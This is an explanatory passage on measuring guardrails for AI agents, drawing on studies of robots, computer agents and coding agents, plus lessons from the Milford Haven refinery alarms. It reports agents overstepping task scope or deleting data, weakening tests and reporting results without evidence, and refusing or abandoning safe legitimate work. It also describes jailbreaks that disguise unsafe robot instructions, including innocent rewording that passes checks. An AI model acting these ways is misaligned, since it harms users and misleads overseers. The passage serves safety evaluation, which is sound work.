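*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured flags and harm separately for robots. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind ROGUE-AI, put six guardrails, one at a time, around the same simulated household robot, which was controlled by the language model GPT-4o. They gave the robot 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, and disguised the unsafe ones with five attack methods.

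The table shows five of the guardrails. An instruction "passed" if the guardrail never stepped in, and harm "followed" if the robot caused the dangerous result in the simulator.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Unsafe instructions that passed | Harm followed | Time on safe tasks, compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% | 48% | 1.0 |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 80% | 36% | 1.03 |
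| RoboGuard | The plan, against rules a language model adapts to the scene | 82% | 24% | 2.77 |
| EMBGuard | The instruction, using a small trained model | 33% | 20% | 0.96 |
| MADRA | The instruction, using a debate between models | 22% | 13% | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe | Each action, using a language model's reasoning | 7% | 6% | 4.45 |

Even without a guardrail, the robot failed to carry out more than half of the unsafe instructions. AgentSpec let through a slightly smaller share than RoboGuard, so anyone comparing only the pass rates would have ranked it slightly ahead, but harm followed a third less often with RoboGuard. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to send a plan back for revision. That can explain the gap only if RoboGuard rejected one plan and approved a later one for some of the instructions counted as passing, which doesn't fit their definition of passing.

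RoboSafe looks best in the table, but it barely distinguished unsafe instructions from safe ones. It stepped in on 93 percent of unsafe instructions and 91 percent of safe ones. The robot completed 11 percent of its safe tasks with RoboSafe and 65 percent without a guardrail.

A guardrail can sometimes stop more harm without making more false stops. The sixth guardrail, Llama Guard 3 Vision, wrongly stopped 22 percent of safe tasks when it checked the robot's written plan, but only 3 percent when it checked the instruction. Harm followed in about a fifth of the unsafe cases either way. But checking the instruction depends on the wording revealing the danger. When an attack reworded requests to sound innocent, 67 percent passed the check, compared with an average of 40 percent across all five attacks. The check would probably do no better with an honest request that is dangerous only in a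 particular room.

The time figures can mislead too, because a task that a guardrail blocks ends early and lowers the average. This makes EMBGuard appear to speed up the robot. When the researchers timed the guardrails alone, RoboSafe took 23 seconds per safe task and AgentSpec took almost no time.

The rankings were the same when DeepSeek-V3.2 controlled the robot, but both models are much weaker than the best available now. A more capable robot would probably carry out more of the unsafe instructions that get past a guardrail, which would narrow the gap between how many instructions pass and how many cause harm.

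### The right flag for the wrong reason

EMBGuard takes an image of a scene and a proposed action as input, and reports whether the action is risky, what type of risk it poses and which objects create the hazard. *EmbGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plant on a windowsill above a power strip. Watering the plant is dangerous, but moving the power strip is safe, and so is watering the plant afterwards.

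Two versions of EMBGuard were tested on 329 real scenes. When they correctly flagged a risky action, the larger version identified the hazard only 15 percent of the time and the smaller version 7 percent. GPT-5.1, the best general-purpose model on this measure, scored 33 percent. People scored 64 percent on a smaller sample, which suggests that some scenes were hard to interpret or had more than one reasonable description.

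The reason a guardrail gives may not matter if it only blocks the action, but it matters more if the agent uses that reason to choose a precaution. In one example, a kettle stands on a wet sink and the guardrail reports a risk of slipping, so the agent takes a general precaution that leaves the electrical danger in place. Choi and colleagues gave guardrail reports to three language models and compared the models' precautions with those people had chosen. The precautions matched 90 percent of the time when the reported risk type and hazard were both right, 59 percent when only the hazard was wrong, and 28 percent when both were wrong.

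These figures may exaggerate the effect of a wrong explanation. A scene that is easy for the guardrail to interpret is probably also easy for the model choosing the precaution. A fairer test would give the same model the same scene twice, once with the correct explanation and once with a wrong one.

A matched control can also show that a guardrail flags nearly everything. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrongly flagged 83 percent of the harmless scenes, so its flag on a dangerous scene is weak evidence that it detected the danger. Testers should check that the guardrail does not flag the control.

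### Good judgments that prevent little harm

Guardrails for computer agents can also score well on single actions without preventing much harm. For *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) collected 324 proposed actions and had people label each one as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guardrail, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labeled 80 percent of them correctly.

They then had that guardrail approve or reject an agent's actions during 45 complete tasks. Each task had a safe method and a tempting unsafe one. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that the agent should leave alone. Deleting everything would be easier and still satisfy the request.

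Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guardrail halted the other two. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

A difference of two tasks is too small to establish a reliable benefit, and much smaller than 80 percent accuracy might suggest. All the guardrails did poorly on actions from these harder tasks, where the harmful step usually looked like ordinary progress and was harder to label than an obviously suspicious action.

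### What a coding agent gained and lost

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2027) measured the benefits and the lost work together. They used 461 records of coding agents' failures to write 15 sets of conditional rules. One tells the agent to fix the program when a test fails and not to weaken the test unless the user has asked for that. AgentGuard gives the agent the relevant rules before it acts but doesn't block anything, so it works only if the agent follows them.

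They tested AgentGuard on 100 other tasks, using Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent attempted each task three times with AgentGuard and three times without it. In the table, "abnormal actions" include exceeding the task's scope, damaging the project and reporting results without evidence.

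| Outcome | Runs without AgentGuard | Runs with AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 207 of 300 | 80 of 300 |
| Trap handled correctly | 75 of 300 | 188 of 300 |
| All legitimate work finished | 147 of 300 | 126 of 300 |
| Everything done correctly | 65 of 300 | 105 of 300 |

Reviewers also judged how AgentGuard had changed each of the 300 runs that used it. It prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced one in 7. In 55 runs, including 29 of those 129, the agent lost useful work, often by refusing or abandoning steps that were still safe. The average run took 97 seconds, up from 93, and cost 2.5 percent more.

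AgentGuard was worthwhile on these tasks, since 40 more runs ended with everything done correctly. But every task contained a trap, so the results don't show how often AgentGuard would make an agent abandon ordinary work. If only one real task in a hundred contains a trap, even a small loss on the other 99 could outweigh the benefit, unless the harm AgentGuard prevents is severe. The reviewers also knew which runs had used AgentGuard, because they could see its instructions in the records, and this may have influenced their judgments.

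A company adapting this test should include tasks without traps. It should also include tasks in which the agent has to refuse one step and carry on with the rest, because Dai and Wang identify premature stopping as the main remaining problem.

### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

If a guardrail depends on people responding to its warnings, the test has to measure how many they can handle. On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and the fires burned for two days.

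HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* explains that liquid was being pumped into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. As at Texas City 11 years later, the vessel filled up and the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system. The liquid then reached a flare system that wasn't designed for it, and a pipe failed. HSE found that the control panel gave no adequate overview of the process and that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective.

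Later guidance limits how many alarms an operator should face. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites a widely used guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Slides by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) list similar targets from the international standard IEC 62682. Human Factors 101 also reports that investigators at one Esso site counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes.

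The 10,000 false stops in the earlier example would arrive about once every four minutes, day and night. That is more than twice the recommended average rate for one control-room operator. Checking only irreversible actions would reduce this to about three a day.

The average alarm rate could meet the limit for steady operation even if a hundred alarms arrived in ten minutes and none came for the rest of the day. Such a burst would overwhelm the operator when the alarms mattered most. A company should therefore record the number of alarms in the busiest ten minutes as well as the average, and test the guardrail during an outage or a large repair.

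These limits affect how much protection a company can expect from human approval. HSE's *Control systems* gives 1 in 10 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to act correctly. It allows 1 in 100 at best, and only after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A company can't safely assume either figure for people who face a large number of requests or have turned on automatic approval. It can measure the real figure by mixing a few dangerous requests with normal ones on a disposable copy of the system and counting how many of the dangerous ones people approve.

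### When to measure again

HSE also found that someone had modified the Milford Haven plant without assessing the consequences. Changes after commissioning were the main cause of about a fifth of the control-system failures in HSE's wider study. A test result applies only to the system as it was when tested, so a significant change should trigger a new test.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to test |
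|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | It may choose different actions or obey untrusted text more readily | Rebuilt incidents and ordinary tasks |
| New tool | It may offer a way around the guardrail | Each irreversible action, attempted through the new tool |
| New permission | Actions that used to fail may now succeed | Everything the account can now reach |
| New site | Its equipment, data or layout may create other hazards | Cases based on that site |
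| New kind of user | They may give vaguer instructions or approve more readily | Typical requests and approvals from those users |

A change to the guardrail, the backups or the recovery period should trigger a new test too. An outside provider may update a model or service without the operator noticing, so a small set of cases is worth running on a schedule even if nothing seems to have changed.

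Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan report that the guardrail DeAction scored 58 percent on their benchmark, compared with 84 percent on its developers' benchmark, using the same underlying model.

The new test should include the original cases, with and without the guardrail, so that the results are comparable. Someone should then look at each case separately, because an unchanged average can hide a new failure. ROGUE-AI defines a regression as a rebuilt incident that produced no harm with earlier models but produces a statistically clear effect with the new one, and an improvement as the reverse.

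Three runs with the hazard and three without are too few to establish a regression, because of the 1-in-20 chance of a misleading split described earlier. With five of each, that chance falls to 1 in 252. A company that tests 100 incidents needs even stronger evidence, because a few will look like regressions by luck. It could start with three runs of everything, then repeat only the cases whose results changed.

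### The audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5

Wang and colleagues used their 108 rebuilt incidents to audit a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but got usable results for only 63. In 30 others, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies when the hazard was present. A setup error made the remaining 15 unusable.

On the 63 usable rebuilds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 percent of sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 328 control sessions. The five models tested earlier caused harm in 15 to 35 percent of sessions on the same rebuilds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided harm in five rebuilds where at least four of the earlier models caused it, including the one in which agents deleted files after copying only their iCloud placeholders.

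This is encouraging, but the 95 percent interval for the new model's harm rate runs from 9 to 18 percent, so it may be no safer than the best of the earlier models.

The missing cases make its rate across all 108 rebuilds much less certain. If none of the 45 missing rebuilds would have led to harm, the overall rate would be about 7 percent. If all 45 would have led to harm every time, it would be about 49 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is too wide to quote 12 percent as the result for the full set.

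The 30 filtered cases also need their own category. An agent that receives an empty reply does no damage, so the filter may have worked as a guardrail, but the agent also doesn't complete the user's legitimate task. Counting these cases as safe would hide the lost work, and leaving them out would hide any harm the filter prevented.

Running the full set on one model costs between $0.54 and $47 at list price, based on the five earlier models. Ten times as many runs would cost at most about $470. Staff would still have to fix setup errors, read the surprising transcripts and build cases for their own systems, which would probably cost far more.

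### How a fixed test set goes stale

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative as models improve, as shown by the 23 rebuilds in which only older or weaker models caused harm. Suppose half of a test's cases no longer lead any current model to cause harm, and a new model causes harm in 20 percent of the other half. Its overall harm rate would be 10 percent, which is half its rate on the cases that still matter.

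Developers can also adjust a model or guardrail until it passes the familiar cases, without improving how it handles new ones. A model may also have read about an incident during training. To check for this, Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each rebuild. The models identified the right incident in 12 of the 108 cases. Harm had occurred in 7 of those 12 during the main runs, and in 48 of the other 96, so there is no sign that recognizing an incident helped models avoid harm. However, twelve cases are too few to rule out a modest effect, and future models will have had more chances to read about these events.

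A test set can also become outdated as the system changes. For example, a set written before an agent could make payments contains no mistaken payments. Each new incident, near miss or harm path should therefore lead to a new test case. Some cases should stay hidden from the people who design the guardrail. Dai and Wang did this by keeping their 100 test tasks out of the material they used to write the rules.

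The old cases are still worth keeping, because a company may later switch to a smaller model to save money, and weaker models still cause harm in some of them.
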